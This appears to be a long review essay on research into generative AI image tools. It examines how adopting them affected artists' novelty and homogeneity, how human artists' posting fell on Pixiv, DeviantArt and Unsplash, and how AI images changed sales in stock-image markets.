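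Even if peak novelty does describe an artist's most unusual picture, it can rise just because the artist makes more pictures, without any improvement in their ideas. Suppose an artist makes 10 pictures, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1 for novelty. The average score is 0.5, and the highest is typically about 10/11, or 0.91. With AI, the artist makes 20 pictures, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 0.98. The average drops to 0.49, but the highest score is typically about 0.98 × 20/21, or 0.93. As in the study, peak novelty rises while average novelty falls.

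### More pictures, but a smaller share of novel ones

To find out how much of the gain in novel work comes from extra output, researchers need to know how many novel pictures adopters would have made without AI. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, estimated this number with data from August 2021 to December 2023.

In another invented example, an artist makes 10 pictures a month, of which 2 are novel. With AI, the artist makes 20, of which 3 are novel. The number of novel pictures has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 20% to 15%. At 15%, 10 pictures would include an average of 1.5 novel ones, 0.5 fewer than before. This loss is the dilution effect. The 10 extra pictures add 1.5 novel ones, and this gain is the productivity effect. The net result is one more novel picture a month.

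The real data covered 31,076 people. Zhou and colleagues matched adopters with non-adopters who had posted about as much before Midjourney appeared and were similarly prominent on the site. They repeated the comparison with many samples of matched users.

They also measured novelty in a new way. They again had BLIP-2 describe each picture, then reduced the embedding of each description to five numbers, the picture's coordinates in a five-dimensional space. Next they calculated the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the pictures. In two dimensions, this is like stretching a rubber band around pins on a board. The pictures at the corners of the hull counted as novel. Every hull also included descriptions of 21,384 historical paintings, so that a subject painters had already covered wouldn't count as new.

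To separate the two effects, the researchers randomly discarded about 48% of the adopters' pictures to match the non-adopters' output. Adopters then had 2.1% fewer corner pictures than non-adopters, compared with 2.2% more when all their pictures were counted. The extra output therefore accounted for a difference of about 4.3 percentage points on average, and up to 6.6 by the end of 2023.

So adopters made almost twice as many pictures but only about 4% more novel ones. Geometry explains part of this gap. If all the pictures were points on a line, there would be exactly two end points, however many pictures there were. In five dimensions, more pictures usually create more corners, but the number of corners tends to grow much more slowly than the number of pictures. The share of corner pictures would therefore fall even if the adopters' ideas stayed just as varied.

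The comparison at equal output avoids this problem and shows a small dilution. It may overstate the dilution, because the researchers discarded pictures at random, while an artist who could post only half as many would probably keep the more interesting half.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a "human-AI effect", in which artists find ideas at a higher rate with a generator than without one. They found no evidence of it. This weakens the claim that generators make artists more inventive, but it matters less for the view that people can innovate by selecting from a generator's output, because the study covered only published pictures and couldn't measure how much selecting, of the kind Bennett Miller did, lay behind them.

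### Who made the novel pictures

A few people made a disproportionate share of the novel pictures. Among adopters who made at least one corner picture, the top 10% made nearly 35% of the group's corner pictures before AI tools arrived. Their share grew after the first version of Midjourney, which Zhou and colleagues date to February 2022, some months before the tool opened to the public. By the end of 2023, their share had fallen to about 23%. The share made by the top 10% of non-adopters stayed above 30% throughout.

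The researchers call the top 20% of these contributors "masterminds" and the rest a "hive mind". The masterminds may just be prolific, since they made 4.4 times as many pictures as the others. The researchers also ranked people by their total contribution over the whole period, so those at the top would be expected to have contributed novel pictures repeatedly. The falling share of the top 10% is better evidence that novel work had spread to more people.

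Artists who had explored a narrow range of subjects before AI increased their output the most, which gave them the largest gain in novel pictures. Those who had already explored widely kept producing about as much as before. Zhou and Lee had found that favourites were also spread slightly more evenly among adopters than among non-adopters, but the difference could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues saw no faster expansion of adopters' ideas after Midjourney's release, but they did see it after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in late 2022. They suggest that artists could pursue niche subjects once they had a model they could download, fine-tune and combine with tools for controlling composition. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare Midjourney users with Stable Diffusion users. The adopter group also included people who hadn't started using AI yet, so its results would have changed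 as more of them did.

### What the novelty scores leave out

Both studies measured the novelty of a picture's content from a short description of it, which leaves out most of what made many famous pictures new. A Cubist portrait and an ordinary one might both be described as "a painting of a woman with a guitar". An artist who broke the rules of a style, which Boden calls transformational creativity, could therefore score no higher than one who followed them. A picture with an unusual combination of subjects, such as a giraffe ironing a submarine, would score very well.

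Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers novelty, not value. They give the example of Picasso's combination of Western and African art, which could be valuable without lying at the edge of the space of ideas.

Visual novelty should capture some of what the descriptions miss, and both its average and its peak fell among adopters. But it is measured with DINOv2, which is an imperfect measure of style. In Frochte's tests, DINOv2 often placed an artist's works closer to another artist's than to one another. The fall in visual novelty is a reason to doubt that adopters were inventing new styles, but it doesn't rule out that a few were.

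The extra favourites show that viewers liked the new work, but they may not show that it had artistic value, because viewers may like a picture for looking familiar. Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred typical designs at first and came to prefer unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. A person scrolling through an art site usually sees a picture once. Adopters may also have reached a friendlier audience, since some were now posting in communities for people who like AI art.

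In Zhou and Lee's study, adopters whose subjects became more novel tended to gain favourites, while some of those whose pictures became more visually novel tended to lose them. Viewers on this site apparently rewarded new subjects as long as the pictures didn't look too strange.

Artists also choose whether to adopt AI. Someone with a burst of enthusiasm for making pictures may post more, try more subjects and experiment with a generator, all in the same month. A difference-in-differences estimate would then count the effects of that enthusiasm as effects of AI. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this and concluded that such bursts didn't explain their results. Zhou and colleagues built a second comparison group, a weighted mix of non-adopters whose range of ideas had closely tracked the adopters' before Midjourney, and got similar results. These checks make the findings more credible, but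 checks of past behaviour can't fully rule out enthusiasm that begins when an artist adopts AI. Zhou and colleagues describe their findings as only suggestive of a causal relationship.

Some artists counted as non-adopters may have used AI secretly, which would make the two groups look more alike than adopters and non-adopters really are. According to Zhou and colleagues, their main results would still hold if 30% of the comparison group were hidden users, but the estimated effects would be only about half their true size.

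### Are AI pictures becoming more alike?

The comparisons of adopters and non-adopters end in 2023. Data on later tools come mainly from sites where everyone uses AI, so they can show whether AI pictures are growing more alike, but not whether the artists would have made more varied work without AI.

*Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) analysed about six million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion and the pictures they make with them. The prompts dated from October 2023 to April 2024. The pictures mostly became more varied until February, then clearly less varied. Prompts became more repetitive at about the same time.

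One likely reason for the decline is the release in January 2024 of Pony Diffusion XL, a family of models that respond to fixed tags for quality and content. These tags were absent from earlier prompts but appeared in almost 40% of prompts in February. Two months is a short period, but the decline complicates the idea that downloadable models lead artists into niche subjects, because a popular one can also lead thousands of people to type the same tags.

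In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) studied newer tools over a longer period, using 130,882 images from the site Artbreeder dated April 2024 to May 2025. In the site's daily "remix parties", users start from one image and repeatedly modify each other's pictures with Stable Diffusion or a newer model, FLUX. Youngblood and colleagues report that the pictures in a party converge on common themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

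But the convergence is tiny. Pictures made one standard deviation later were only 0.01 standard deviations less novel. People's inputs mattered far more. When the prompt was one standard deviation more unusual, the picture was about 0.25 standard deviations more unusual. For the picture being remixed, the figure was about 0.46. This agrees with the drawing experiment by Rondini and colleagues, in which the AI's results depended heavily on having a human idea.

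Artbreeder users also gave unusual pictures about 4% more likes for each standard deviation of novelty, but were about 1% less likely to remix them. So viewers sometimes prefer unfamiliar pictures, but a new idea is unlikely to become a style if people admire it without building on it.

In creative work generally, people who use AI tend to produce more similar results. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 studies comparing people working with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. The analysis included some visual art, but most of the evidence came from text tools, according to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. The researchers told Dolan that their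 findings "do not show that using AI reduces creativity", since each person's work can improve while everyone's work becomes more alike.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that research on this subject, including both Zhou studies, too often confuses similar expression with similar ideas. That is a little unfair to Zhou and Lee, who measured subjects and visuals separately. Burtch's stronger objection is that artists on a sharing site have no common task, so their pictures may become more alike because audience tastes have changed, not because AI has narrowed their ideas.

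To get around this, Burtch studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 coding contests, in which all entrants work on the same problem. After ChatGPT's release, the wording of the code became more similar, but the approaches to the problem didn't. Burtch attributes this to people still choosing the approach themselves and leaving the routine details to AI, which tends to fill them in the same way for everyone.

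The explanation was about code, but it also fits the pictures quite well. Someone who types "a whale in a teapot" has chosen the subject and left the light, palette and finish to the generator. If many artists work like this, their pictures will look more alike even as some of their subjects become stranger, which is roughly what Zhou and Lee found. The generators' tendencies then matter a great deal. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, had people judge how much pictures varied in a detail that the prompt left open, such as the colour of an apple. They report that current generators often produce pictures with little variety.

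Asking for originality may not be enough to prevent this. Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 websites that graduate students had built for different businesses with Lovable, a tool that turns written instructions into a finished site. The students' grades depended partly on avoiding "generic AI aesthetics". Even so, 64 of the 73 home pages fell into six groups of similar designs, although other reasonable settings for the analysis gave three to twelve groups. The study had no comparison set of sites built without AI, so we can't tell how much of the similarity Lovable caused. Students with more typical designs were about as satisfied with their work as the others. Each had seen mainly their own site, and they couldn't tell from it how many others looked the same.

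## What human artists did on sharing sites after AI images arrived

Most artists on sharing sites never adopted a generator, at least not openly. AI images could still draw viewers away from them or make them unwilling to post. The most complete evidence comes from Pixiv, the Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, where Kim and colleagues collected records of every post, not just those by popular artists.

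### Pixiv after NovelAI

NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, for as little as $10 a month. Other tools already existed, but NovelAI mattered much more on Pixiv, where 359,701 posts had its tag by July 2025, compared with fewer than 12,000 each for DALL-E and Midjourney.

In November 2022, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. These shares rely mainly on what uploaders declared. Pixiv also runs detection software, and users report suspicious pictures, such as one of a character with six fingers.

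Hardly any established artists switched to AI. Of those who had posted before the launch, 0.49% of illustrators and 0.27% of comic artists later posted mostly AI images. Illustrators who joined after the launch made almost 90% of the AI pictures. Those newcomers posted about 15 pictures a month each, while established illustrators averaged 1.6. The adoption figures don't count artists who use AI for a rough sketch and draw the finished picture themselves.

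Kim and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 674,668 established illustrators with 59,887 comic artists between April 2021 and March 2023. They chose comic artists for the comparison because NovelAI could produce usable single illustrations but couldn't reliably draw the same character in panel after panel, as a comic requires. When the researchers twice gave it the same prompt, for a character in a business suit playing the guitar, the details of the guitar and the shirt didn't match.

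The two groups' uploads moved in parallel before the launch. Afterwards, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The researchers estimated this with Poisson regression, which suits counts with many zeros. The coefficient was −0.107, which converts to a percentage as e^(−0.107) − 1 = −0.101. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be from about 5% to 15%.

The design probably understates the fall. AI images reached comics too, and illustrations made up more than 40% of posts for about a fifth of the people classed as comic artists. Artists who stopped posting altogether also dropped out of the data after their last post, instead of being counted as having no uploads. If more illustrators than comic artists stopped, the estimate misses part of the effect.

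### Who cut back

The most productive 1% of illustrators, who had posted more than 12 pictures a month before the launch, reduced their uploads by about 15%. The rest of the top half reduced theirs by 7% to 10%. The less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues tentatively attribute this increase to AI helping less experienced artists with sketches and details. The typical illustrator posted about once a month, so a 7% increase is less than one extra picture a year.

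The 10.1% is a change in the total number of pictures, so a prolific artist affects it much more than an occasional one. If 99 illustrators each post one picture a month and another posts 21, the total is 120. If the prolific one drops to 14, the total falls to 113, or by about 6%, even though the other 99 post as much as before. For the same reason, researchers who follow only prominent artists are likely to find larger falls. Kim and colleagues note that earlier studies of such artists reported falls of 21% to 38%.

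The researchers also looked at commercial illustrators, the roughly 2% who linked to pages selling subscriptions, books or similar products in most of their posts. Their uploads fell by 14.3% relative to those of commercial comic artists, while other illustrators' uploads fell by 9.4% relative to those of other comic artists. These figures don't show that commercial illustrators cut back more than other illustrators, because commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists.

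The study's coefficients imply that, relative to non-commercial comic artists, posting fell by about 4% among commercial illustrators and 9% among other illustrators. The 14.3% figure is large because commercial comic artists increased their posting so much. AI may have kept commercial illustrators from sharing in that growth, but something particular to commercial comics could also explain the gap.

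### Lost bookmarks and crowded franchises

Pixiv users can save pictures by bookmarking them, and some later pay for the illustrator's subscriptions, commissions or books. Each bookmark has a date, so Kim and colleagues could count how many a picture received each month. After the launch, bookmarks on human-made illustrations fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to those on comics, depending on the statistical model. Illustrators have less reason to post new work if each picture gets less attention.

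AI images competed seriously for that attention. They averaged 63 bookmarks a month in roughly their first three months on the site, compared with 75 for human-made illustrations. But a rough calculation suggests that AI images can't account for the whole loss. If viewers had saved the same total number of illustrations as before, and AI images made up 22% of the new ones, human artists would have lost about a fifth of their bookmarks. Some viewers may have turned from illustrations to comics, which would widen the gap by adding bookmarks to comics as well as taking them from illustrations. The bookmark trends also weren't perfectly parallel beforehand. They diverged in August 2022, when Japan's largest fair for self-published comics held its first summer event since the pandemic break.

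Kim and colleagues then tested whether illustrators suffered more where AI images were more common. Most Pixiv art is fan art of characters from games, manga and anime, so the researchers sorted it into 56 franchises, with a separate category for original work. For each, they calculated

AI invasion = AI illustrations per month after the launch / all illustrations per month before it

A franchise that had 1,000 illustrations a month and then gained 300 AI images a month would score 0.3. The video game *Genshin Impact* scored highest, at roughly 0.6. The manga series *Jujutsu Kaisen* and *Detective Conan* scored less than 0.005.

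Human artists' uploads and bookmarks fell more in franchises with higher scores. The fitted trend implies that a franchise scoring 0.6 had an extra fall of about 8% in uploads and about 50% in bookmarks, compared with a franchise with no AI images. The evidence is much weaker for uploads, where chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 7.5% of the time. AI users also chose which characters to generate, so the high-scoring franchises may have differed from the others in ways that affected human artists too.

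### How exposed illustrators responded

Pixiv artists label their pictures with tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform", which help viewers find them. Kim and colleagues identified the 10% of tags with the largest influx of AI images, and the 15% of illustrators whose earlier work was most exposed to that influx through its tags. Before the launch, the affected tags made up about 20% of the tags these illustrators used. Afterward, that share fell by about 2 percentage points, while other illustrators used the affected tags slightly more.

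Artists can change their tags without changing what they draw. An illustrator might keep drawing black-haired girls but stop tagging the hair color, so that the drawings don't appear in search results full of AI images.

Exposed illustrators also spread their work over more franchises. Someone who had drawn only *Pokémon* characters might start drawing *Naruto* as well. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a hedge against AI images taking over any one franchise. The increase was 0.06 franchises a month relative to less exposed illustrators, or about one extra franchise a month for every 17 illustrators.

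Both changes could have happened without AI. The researchers identified the exposed illustrators by what they had drawn before the launch, so the group would include people who were temporarily absorbed in one popular game. When their interest faded, they would use fewer of its tags and draw more varied characters anyway. Researchers could see how much of the pattern this explains by sorting illustrators by their 2021 work alone and checking whether the exposed ones had begun to change before October 2022. Kim and colleagues call the evidence on these responses suggestive.

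### DeviantArt and the artists who held back

The new generator on Pixiv came from an outside company, but DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest art-sharing sites, launched its own, DreamUp, in November 2022. At first, the site made artists' work available for AI training unless they opted out. It changed its terms within hours because of the backlash, according to Artnet News' *DeviantArt's New A.I. Generator Angers Artists*.

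Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied what artists on DeviantArt did after AI images arrived. The sample was artists whose work the site had featured on its daily page before 2021 and who had stayed active. Lin excluded anyone who had tagged a work as AI-made, then compared 4,388 digital artists, whose work image generators can imitate, with 559 makers of craft objects such as jewellery and dolls, which generators can't make.

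After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works a month relative to the craft makers. The uncertainty range is about 6% to 34%, so the estimate doesn't clearly differ from the 10.1% on Pixiv. It also depends partly on a few extremely busy months, and the fall was 14% when Lin capped the counts for those months. Craft makers posted slightly more after the launch, which accounts for some of the gap. But the study leaves out artists who deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data, so it may understate the fall.

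Lin's most useful evidence comes from 1,467 of these artists who also had a professional or business account on Instagram. Among them, digital artists' uploads to DeviantArt fell by 24% relative to craft makers', but their uploads to Instagram fell by only a statistically insignificant 6%. Lin concludes that the digital artists were still making as much art but withholding some from DeviantArt, because they worried about AI training or wanted to show their anger.

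This is plausible, but the Instagram figure is too imprecise to prove it. The true change could be anything from a fall of 18% to a rise of 8%. The 24% fall on DeviantArt was only marginally significant in this smaller group, though leaving out the artists with the most erratic output made it 32% and clearly significant. Lin also didn't ask the artists why they posted less. Holding back new pictures gave them only limited protection, since their old ones were still on the site. Lin says DeviantArt began excluding pictures from training by default after two days, so distrust of the site may explain the lasting fall better than the training rule.

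The artists did not selectively hold back their best work. On Instagram, pictures that artists had also posted on DeviantArt got more likes and comments than pictures they hadn't, and the gap was about the same before and after DreamUp. More popular artists also didn't cut back noticeably more than less popular ones. Lin suggests that artists still wanted to show their skills because game and animation companies look for talent on DeviantArt.

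DeviantArt also had a larger share of artists who used AI than Pixiv, at 11% of Lin's sample. However, Lin counted anyone with at least one AI-tagged work, while Kim and colleagues counted only those who posted mostly AI images. Established artists who adopted AI posted 55% to 60% more. Some newcomers posted hundreds of AI pictures a month, but their pictures tended to get fewer downloads each than those of artists who had joined earlier.

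### Photographers whose pictures trained AI

A study of photographers shows more clearly how people react when their work becomes training data. In 2020, the free stock-photo site Unsplash released 25,000 images that companies could use to train commercial AI systems. Christian Peukert, Alexander Staub and three colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with those whose pictures weren't. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Staub's university, the two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, the photographers in the release uploaded around 40% fewer new images than the others and were more likely to leave the site.

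The public didn't yet have text-to-image tools in 2020, so photographers losing viewers to AI images can't explain the early part of this reaction. The reaction grew stronger after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out. By then, photographers knew much more about what AI companies could do with their pictures and also faced competition from AI images, so either could explain the increase.

Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, as did people with more pictures in the release. Photographers whose pictures were released were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that doesn't allow AI training on its images. Joining looks like an attempt to protect their work as well as a protest, although the money may also have attracted them. As on DeviantArt, the researchers found no significant change in what photographers posted on Instagram.

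The withdrawal had a small effect on the site's variety. Peukert and colleagues estimate that over three years the release made new images about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive. Li's model of human and AI creators assumes that AI depends on a continuing supply of human work. The withdrawal is some evidence that training on people's work can reduce that supply. But the people in the study were giving their photographs away, and an illustrator who relies on a public portfolio to find clients has more to lose by withdrawing it.

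### Competition or protest?

If artists posted less because of competition, they should have lost viewers and cut back most where AI images were most common. If they were instead protesting or protecting themselves, they should have cut back on the site they objected to, even if they hadn't lost viewers there.

On DeviantArt, the evidence favours protest as the explanation. Lin found no clear loss of views or downloads per work among digital artists. Favourites, the closest equivalent to Pixiv's bookmarks, fell by an estimated 6%. That fall was not statistically significant, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 21% unlikely. Using a simpler statistical method, Lin did find significant falls in favourites and comments, but attributes them to a small number of hugely popular works. The timing also fits a protest. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had been available for months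 before DeviantArt launched its own generator, but most artists on the site didn't voice concerns until that launch.

On Pixiv, competition is the better explanation. Pixiv hadn't launched NovelAI, so artists had less reason to boycott the site, and their bookmarks fell sharply, especially in the franchises with the most AI images. But competition within a franchise seems to explain only part of the fall in uploads. In a franchise that scored 0.3, the middle of the range, the extra fall in uploads was only about 4%. The rest could be due to AI images drawing viewers across franchises, or to artists being discouraged or angry about AI in general. Kim and colleagues can't distinguish between these causes because they had no evidence of the artists' motives.

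The Chinese site Lofter added an AI image generator in March 2023, while another Chinese site, Graffiti Kingdom, banned AI-made art. Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose report in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* that artists became less active on Lofter and more active on Graffiti Kingdom. Lin reports that an earlier version of the study put the decline on Lofter at 40% to 50%, and that the decline continued even after Lofter removed the generator.

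Lofter said its tool was only for profile pictures and was trained only on data from open-source databases, according to RADII's *Creatives in China Are Pissed About Lofter’s A.I. Art Generator*. It also promised 10,000 yuan (about $1,440) in compensation for copied works. Artists protested anyway, and a related hashtag on the social network Weibo got around 90 million views in less than six hours. If Lofter's description was accurate, the tool competed little with artists directly and used none of their work for training. Huang and colleagues argue that artists on both sites inferred from their site's decision how much it valued human work, and reacted to that rather than to the tool or the enforcement of the ban.

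But protest and competition are hard to separate completely. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* lists the three main concerns the researchers found in artists' posts: the risk of replacement, the low quality of AI images and copyright infringement. Artists who fear replacement may leave a site in protest at competition that hasn't reached them yet.

How an art site should respond depends on the reason. If artists are losing viewers, the site could help by giving human-made work separate pages or limiting mass uploads, both of which Kim and colleagues suggest. If artists object to how the site treats their work, separate pages won't win them back, but asking permission before training AI on it might. Lin proposes a market in which artists could choose whether to sell their work to AI companies for training.

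### What uploads can't show about income

None of these studies shows how much money artists lost. Pixiv illustrators post pictures free to attract people who may later buy something. An illustrator who moves half of those pictures behind a subscription will post fewer free ones without necessarily earning less, while another may get fewer commissions but post as often as before. Kim and colleagues didn't have data on earnings, and many of the artists also sell their work on other sites. Lin found no clear change in the prices of paid downloads, but only 252 artists sold enough of them to be included. Sales records and commission prices are better evidence of displacement.

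The fall in bookmarks is still a warning sign for income, because illustrators have fewer potential customers when fewer people notice their work. But we don't know how many bookmarks lead to one paying customer, so a 30% loss of bookmarks could mean a much smaller or larger loss of income.

The studies also cover an early period. The Pixiv data end in March 2023, six months after NovelAI's launch, partly because in May Pixiv restricted large-scale AI uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI images. Lin's data end in December 2023. Since then, artists may have got used to AI images and gone back to posting, or the much better tools of 2026 may have driven more of them away.

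### Can the tools now draw a comic?

Comic artists fared better on Pixiv because the generator of 2022 couldn't draw the same character twice. That protection has weakened considerably. NovelAI now lets users supply a picture of a character and generate new pictures of that character, according to its *Precise Reference*. The tool is still limited for comics because if a user supplies several characters for one picture, it blends them together instead of drawing them side by side.

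General-purpose tools have moved in the same direction. ChatGPT Images 2.0 lets paying users make up to eight images from one prompt, and characters are supposed to stay the same across them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's examples include page-long manga made from a single picture and a written prompt. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) reported that the company also promised more faithful manga styles. OpenAI says Images 2.5, the successor to Images 2.0, is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos.

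Researchers have also built systems specifically for comics. *MangaFlow* (2026) describes one that divides a story into sections, lays out the pages, draws each panel and adds the dialogue. It reuses reference pictures of characters and places throughout a section so that they look more consistent from panel to panel. In one demonstration, it turned a simple prompt into a four-page manga.

Longer stories are still difficult. In *Improving Long-Form Manga Creation with AI*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, someone who had generated dozens of pages of a colour manga said the biggest difficulty was keeping the panels consistent. Faces, clothes, lighting and characters' positions tended to change between panels, even with detailed prompts. This is one person's experience, but Kim and colleagues saw the same kinds of faults in NovelAI's images of guitars and shirts.

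An artist who draws one-page jokes about a single character is therefore probably much more exposed to competition from AI now than in 2022, while one who draws a long serial with a large cast still has some protection. Researchers repeating the Pixiv study with current tools will need a different comparison group. If AI images now harm comic artists and illustrators equally, comparing the two groups would show no effect, however much both had lost.

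## What happened to sales, prices and sellers in markets for images

Data from markets where people buy images are more direct evidence of lost income than upload counts, but none of the studies so far tracks all of an artist's earnings.

### A stock library that let AI into some markets

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites, which offers almost half a billion pictures and videos. Customers subscribe for a set number of images, and the contributor receives 33% of the price of each one used. On a $30 plan that covers ten images, the contributor earns about $1 per image, for photographs and AI-generated images alike.

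In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Contributors had to label the images, and the site suspended the accounts of people it caught lying. It still banned AI images that showed real brands or were meant for news, mainly because of copyright concerns.

Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a small market. They used difference-in-differences to compare about 1,450 markets open to AI images, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand markets where AI images were not allowed, such as "Starbucks". The sample contained nearly 3.3 million images by about 62,000 contributors. Before the announcement, uploads and sales had followed similar trends in the open and closed markets.

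### How extra pictures can shrink a market

Cheaper production doesn't guarantee that a market grows, and Goldberg and Lam built a simple model to show why. In the model, some sellers can make pictures cheaply by conventional means and others can do so with AI. Each seller compares the cost with the likely sales, then decides whether and how to make a picture. Buyers like a large selection, but searching takes effort, so they visit the site only if they expect to find something suitable. A buyer who visits looks at one picture at random and buys it if it suits.

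Suppose 100 sellers offer one picture each, 60 people search for a picture, and half of them buy one, making 30 sales. AI sellers then add 100 equally appealing pictures, and the larger selection attracts another 30 people. If half of the 90 searchers buy, total sales rise by 50%, to 45. But those sales are spread over 200 pictures, so the original 100 get 22.5 of them, 25% fewer than before.

Now suppose the AI pictures are poor. They attract no extra buyers, and only one in ten people who see one buys it. Thirty buyers see an AI picture and 3 buy it, while the other thirty see a conventional picture and 15 buy it. Sales drop from 30 to 18 because half the buyers see a poor picture instead of a conventional one, an effect Goldberg and Lam call congestion. Customers on a real site can scroll past hundreds of thumbnails, so congestion there should be milder.

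### Sales rose, but not for pictures made without AI

Goldberg and Lam's 2025 paper estimated that the markets open to AI gained 119% more new images a month, 88% more active sellers and 48% more sales. The paper's headline figures for images and sales, 78% and 39%, are too low. The changes were estimated on a logarithmic scale, where 0.786 means a rise of e^0.786 − 1 = 1.19, or 119%, as Goldberg and Lam say later in the paper. The sales estimate of 0.390 converts to 48%.

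Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, a talk with a revised title, gave newer estimates:

| Change in markets open to AI | 2025 paper, converted | 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Sellers of non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

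The fall in non-AI sales is a more dependable result than the growth in total sales because it varied less across the 2025 paper's estimates. Non-AI sales fell by 32% to 41%, and total sales grew by 13% to 48%, in the main estimate and three of its checks, which use other assumptions about timing, comparison groups or the statistical model.

One of the paper's checks measures the change in the number of images sold instead of in percentages. In an average month, a market open to AI sold about 3.4 more images in total than it otherwise would have, but about 3.5 fewer non-AI images. AI images must therefore have accounted for about 6.9 sales. Roughly half of those replaced sales of non-AI images and half were additional, though the estimate of the additional half is imprecise.

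Some of the growth may also not be real, because the researchers could see only whether a picture had ever sold, not how many times. If ten customers license the same photograph of a tennis ball, that counts as one sale, but if each licenses a different AI image instead, that counts as ten. Goldberg and Lam argue that most pictures sell only once, because customers want images that others haven't used, and they point out that 73% of the pictures had never sold. But that figure doesn't measure how often the popular ones sold.

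In the six months between the announcement and the new policy, the number of people uploading non-AI pictures to the open markets had already fallen by about 16%, and sales of those pictures by about 13%. Contributors complained on forums about the coming flood of AI images, so some may have left in protest or in anticipation. Customers could also have begun to make their own images with Midjourney or DALL-E 2. A generator would have been more useful for a picture of a tennis ball than for one of a real Starbucks, so the comparison would count any sales lost this way as an effect of the site's policy.

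The figures also don't distinguish sellers who left from sellers who switched to AI, because both stop uploading non-AI pictures. In the 2026 estimates, the number of non-AI sellers and their total sales fell by almost the same percentage, so the average remaining seller sold about as many new pictures as before. But a stock photographer may also depend on pictures uploaded years ago, and the study doesn't measure what happened to those.

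### Quality and variety

Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a program trained on sales from before AI images arrived, which predicted from a picture's embedding whether it would sell. Given one picture that sold and one that didn't, the program ranked them correctly about 72% of the time. By this measure, the quality of new images rose by about 1% in the 2025 paper's main table and by 10% in the 2026 version. Non-AI images also improved, by 2% in the 2026 version. The program measures commercial quality, meaning resemblance to what customers used to buy, so a picture in a wholly new style would probably score badly.

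Goldberg and Lam infer that weaker sellers left. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. That is probably too simple, because in their 2025 paper the researchers take a rise in market concentration among non-AI images as a sign that some of the people who left had been selling a substantial share of the pictures. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, rose from around 1,400 to around 1,940, which is like going from seven equal sellers to five.

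The researchers' view of variety has changed. In 2025 they concluded that AI images made the selection more varied, because the new pictures were somewhat less similar to the old ones and the degree of similarity varied more. But they had already noticed in a sample of markets that the AI images that departed from the old pictures were similar to one another. The 2026 talk puts much more emphasis on this clustering, which Goldberg says may limit the images' value to the market. The clustering fits the experiments in which AI images drifted towards common motifs without human guidance. The talk also reports that sellers of non-AI pictures moved into niches.

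### Niche subjects and pictures of people

The 2025 paper also compares small markets, which had fewer than 374 images before the change, with larger ones, and markets for pictures of people with the rest. Converted from the logarithmic scale, the results are:

| | Small markets | Large markets | Mostly without people | Mostly with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new images | +163% | +85% | +87% | +145% |
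| Non-AI images | −13% | −25% | −23% | −17% |
| Total sales | +63% | +35% | +33% | +59% |
| Non-AI sales | −23% | −38% | −31% | −32% |

Up to 2024, when the data end, sales of non-AI pictures fell less in small markets, such as those for obscure specialities, than in large ones, such as pictures of business meetings. The paper's abstract nevertheless warns that "smaller niche markets are particularly at risk". The chance that a new non-AI picture would sell did fall further in small markets, because sellers there kept uploading nearly as many as before. AI images also made up a larger share of new pictures in small markets, because few people had previously supplied those markets.

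A picture of a recognisable person needs a signed release from the model, which is a problem for AI images when a generated person resembles a real one. Goldberg and Lam think this rule helped photographers of people compete, because fewer of them stopped uploading. But their sales fell as much as sales of pictures without people. The photographers may have stayed because they hoped customers would come back for real faces, or because they had already paid for studios and equipment.

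PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that the stock photographer Robert Kneschke counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023 and 313 million in April 2025, when it also had 342 million photographs. Effects measured in 2023 and early 2024 may be a poor guide to a library with so many AI images.

### Customers who generate their own

A stock site's records also can't show which customers left because they now generate pictures themselves. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined this shift when reviewing Getty Images' plan to buy its rival Shutterstock. Its report, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), concluded that the merger would not substantially reduce competition in stock images, partly because generative AI was becoming a serious competitor. It concluded that the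 merger would substantially reduce competition in news and celebrity pictures in the UK, where customers need a photograph of something that happened.

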